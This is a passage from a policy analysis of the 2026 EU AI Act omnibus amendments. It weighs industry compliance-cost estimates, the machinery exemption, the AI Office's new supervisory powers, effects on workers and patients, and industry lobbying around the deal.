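COCIR's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, a March 2026 letter to the Parliament and the Council, gave the most detailed costs. Citing the Commission's original impact assessment, it said an SME could pay up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year after that for one high-risk system. It also cited a higher initial figure of €600,000 from a 2025 study published by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture capital firm. That study's estimates included more than €200,000 for outside certification, about €100,000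 a year for compliance staff, and 10–20% of managers' time.

The German AI Association (KIBV) represents AI companies with an interest in lighter rules, so its study is not an independent estimate. It called the omnibus a "necessary corrective" to disproportionate burdens on start-ups and SMEs (KIBV, 2026). The €600,000 estimate is also for a company that needs outside certification, while most providers of Annex III systems can assess their own compliance.

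The figures support the argument that a fixed cost hurts small firms more. The letter equates €600,000 with 30–40% of an SME's profit, which implies a profit of €1.5 million to €2 million. For a group with a profit of €1 billion, the same bill would be 0.06%. But a group that sells dozens of AI products would probably save more in total, even if it can share staff and procedures between them. An exemption without a size limit therefore gives small firms more relief relative to their size, though large groups may get most of the total savings.

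Nobody has published the data needed to check that division. DigitalEurope says that "SMEs and innovative scale-ups" make up 95% of Europe's medical technology companies, but that share is unremarkable because SMEs make up 99% of all EU companies. It also does not show who sells the AI, since large groups might account for most AI-enabled devices even if they are only 5% of the companies. For machinery, Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* reported that VDMA, the German industry association, called the negotiations a last chance to make the Act suitable for SMEs. VDMA's appeal gave no breakdown of the benefit by company size.

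After the deal in May, DigitalEurope announced that moving the AI rules for machinery into machinery law would save a typical SME up to €600,000 in "duplicative" first-year costs. That figure is almost certainly too high, because it comes from a study of the total cost of high-risk compliance, not just the part that machinery law duplicates. Machine makers will still have to meet equivalent technical requirements once the Commission has added them to machinery law. They will save the difference between the cost of complying with two legal frameworks and the cost of complying with one, which nobody has estimated.

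Manufacturers outside the EU gain too, because product law applies to a forklift sold in the EU wherever it was made. The Act's definition of a small mid-cap does not seem to require a firm to be based in the EU, so an American software firm with 600 employees could apparently use the simplified form. The Commission's count of firms excludes such companies. KIBV argued that the Act puts European start-ups at a disadvantage to international competitors, but concessions open to both do little to correct that. They could still help European firms somewhat more, because a start-up often depends on its home market while a foreign competitor can sell elsewhere first.

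### Model developers and the companies that build on them

A change in supervision mainly benefits large technology companies. The AI Office alone now supervises AI in very large online platforms and most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The exceptions are regulated products, critical infrastructure, and some systems in finance, law enforcement and justice. The Commission expected at least 230 such systems based on general-purpose models, plus up to 100 embedded in platforms.

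Companies that build AI systems on their own models can deal with one authority instead of up to 27. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model still answers to the national authority in each country where it sells the tool. It gains a clearer right to help from its suppliers, but nobody has estimated what that right is worth.

The large companies also face stronger supervision. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, the AI Office can inspect their premises and charge them for investigations that reveal a breach. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until they cooperate. Whether the companies gain overall will depend on how often the AI Office uses these powers.

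### Notified bodies and national authorities

Manufacturers pay notified bodies for outside assessments. The March position would have absorbed most of this new business into ordinary product assessments, but the legislators preserved it by keeping eleven product groups under the Act. Notified bodies must still recruit people who understand machine learning, without help from the law. The law does let a body that works under several product laws apply for one AI Act designation covering all of them, which mostly helps large testing groups.

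Notified bodies will also get work from the AI Office. When a high-risk system under the Office's supervision needs an outside assessment, the Commission must have a notified body carry it out, and the provider pays that body directly.

National authorities lose some work to the AI Office. The Commission assumed that without the change, member states would need at least 117 specialists, with at least ten in each of ten countries and at least one in each of the other seventeen. The AI Office would need 55. At €60,000 per person, member states would save about €7 million a year and the EU budget would pay about €3.3 million, which gives the estimated net saving of €3.7 million. The exceptions in the final law reduce the saving, because authorities still need specialists for the systems they continue to supervise.

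### Workers, patients and consumers

The Commission estimated the savings in euros but put no figure on lost protection. Its staff acknowledged that a later start could delay the benefits for fundamental rights. They considered the delay proportionate because applying the rules on time might have been unworkable or extremely expensive. They expected no change in safety, but they were assessing the November proposal, which did not include the machinery transfer or the new definition of a safety component.

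The delay can harm people even if no authority records it. In the earlier example, recruitment software shortlists 30% of majority applicants but only 18% of equally qualified minority applicants. If 1,000 minority applicants a year go through the software, the bias keeps 120 of them off the shortlist, or 160 over the sixteen months of delay. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, but a rejected applicant would first have to suspect the software. The high-risk rules would require the provider to look for the bias before selling the software.

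This example assumes that the provider would have found and fixed the problem under the original timetable. Without standards, some providers might have done this poorly or withdrawn their products, so applicants probably lose some protection from the delay, but less than its sixteen-month length suggests. Applicants may also gain from the wider permission to use sensitive data, if employers choose to run tests that the law does not require of them.

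The protection of workers who use machines will depend largely on requirements that the Commission has not yet written, and their employers will not have the Act's duties for deployers. Patients keep the Act's protections because medical devices stayed directly under its rules.

The industry argues that the AI Act will also harm patients, by delaying their access to new devices. DigitalEurope says that manufacturers no longer choose the EU as the first place to launch medical devices and that the Act will widen the gap with other markets. That is a reasonable concern about device regulation in general, but the Act's product rules have not yet applied to any device, so they cannot explain existing delays, except perhaps where companies have postponed products in anticipation. DigitalEurope also cites a projection that the Act would reduce AI investment by nearly 20%, but it was made in July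 2021, three years before the Act became law, and is not evidence of the Act's effect.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights may now request any relevant information held under the Act, including in machine-readable form, but they must send the request to the market surveillance authority instead of the company. That authority must respond without undue delay but has no fixed deadline. Equality bodies can still question a company directly where other laws allow it. Where the market surveillance authority is short of staff, people who complain of discrimination could wait longer under the new route.

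### Lobbying and the reactions to the deal

The public record shows what industry asked for more clearly than how much influence it had. COCIR's version of the March letter lists 45 associations, including DigitalEurope, MedTech Europe and the European Round Table for Industry, which represents large companies. Orgalim, which the rapporteurs had declared as a source of input, also signed. SMEunited, which represents small firms, is not on the list. The signatories asked the legislators to move regulated products to Section B, and the Parliament voted to do so that month.

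In Germany's register of lobbyists, Siemens states that it seeks an innovation-friendly and business-friendly implementation of the Act (Lobbyregister, *Innovationsfreundliche Umsetzung des EU AI Act*, 2026). That aim is too general to show whether the company lobbied for the machinery exemption, but its public calls for an end to double regulation leave little doubt that it supports the exemption.

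Siemens's role came up again weeks after the deal, when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's choice of an unpaid AI envoy drew complaints about a conflict of interest. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* described the timing as politically charged because the deal had just given Siemens its exemption.

MedTech Europe had also approached von der Leyen and the member states' ambassadors to the EU, together with COCIR and DigitalEurope, according to its *AI Act deal lands* (2026). It lost, and attributed the different result for industrial AI to "sustained pressure from Germany". Both industries had signed the same letter and made much the same argument. The contrast suggests that the support of a large government mattered more than lobbying alone, although the Parliament's Legal Affairs committee had also singled out machinery for its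 own reasons.

According to LobbyControl's *Report Lobby League 2026* (2026), the 173 companies and associations that each declare at least €1 million a year spend a total of €381.75 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions. This total covers every subject from chemicals to the climate, so it does not show how much was spent on the AI amendments.

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's original proposals with the demands of large technology companies and finds "Big Tech's fingerprints" on the proposals. A match between a demand and a proposal is weaker evidence of influence than a record of a meeting, since smaller firms and public authorities asked for some of the same changes. The analysis dates from January, so it does not cover the product exemption that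 the Parliament added later.

Manufacturers reacted to the deal according to what they gained from it. The German industry federation BDI spoke of "concrete relief for industry" and welcomed both the delay and the machinery change. DigitalEurope celebrated the machinery change as "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0" but regretted that medical devices had not received the same treatment. MedTech Europe noted in June that the later start for products matched one of its main recommendations. It now wants the revision of medical device law to deliver the rest of what it asked for.

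Stan reported complaints about the EU's wider simplification programme from 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies that the news outlet Politico interviewed. A common complaint was that institutions built to write laws are bad at removing them. The chemicals company INEOS called the EU "hardwired" to create rules. The interviews cover many laws besides the AI Act, and a sample of 17 cannot show what most companies think.

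Unions and consumer groups were more concerned about the Commission's new powers than about costs. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for the Parliament's internal market committee, distinguishes administrative simplification from changes to safeguards. Shortening a form while keeping the same information is administrative, and a company can gain from it without anyone else losing. Ending an employer's duty to assign a competent person to oversee an AI system changes a safeguard, and the employer's saving may increase the risk to workers.
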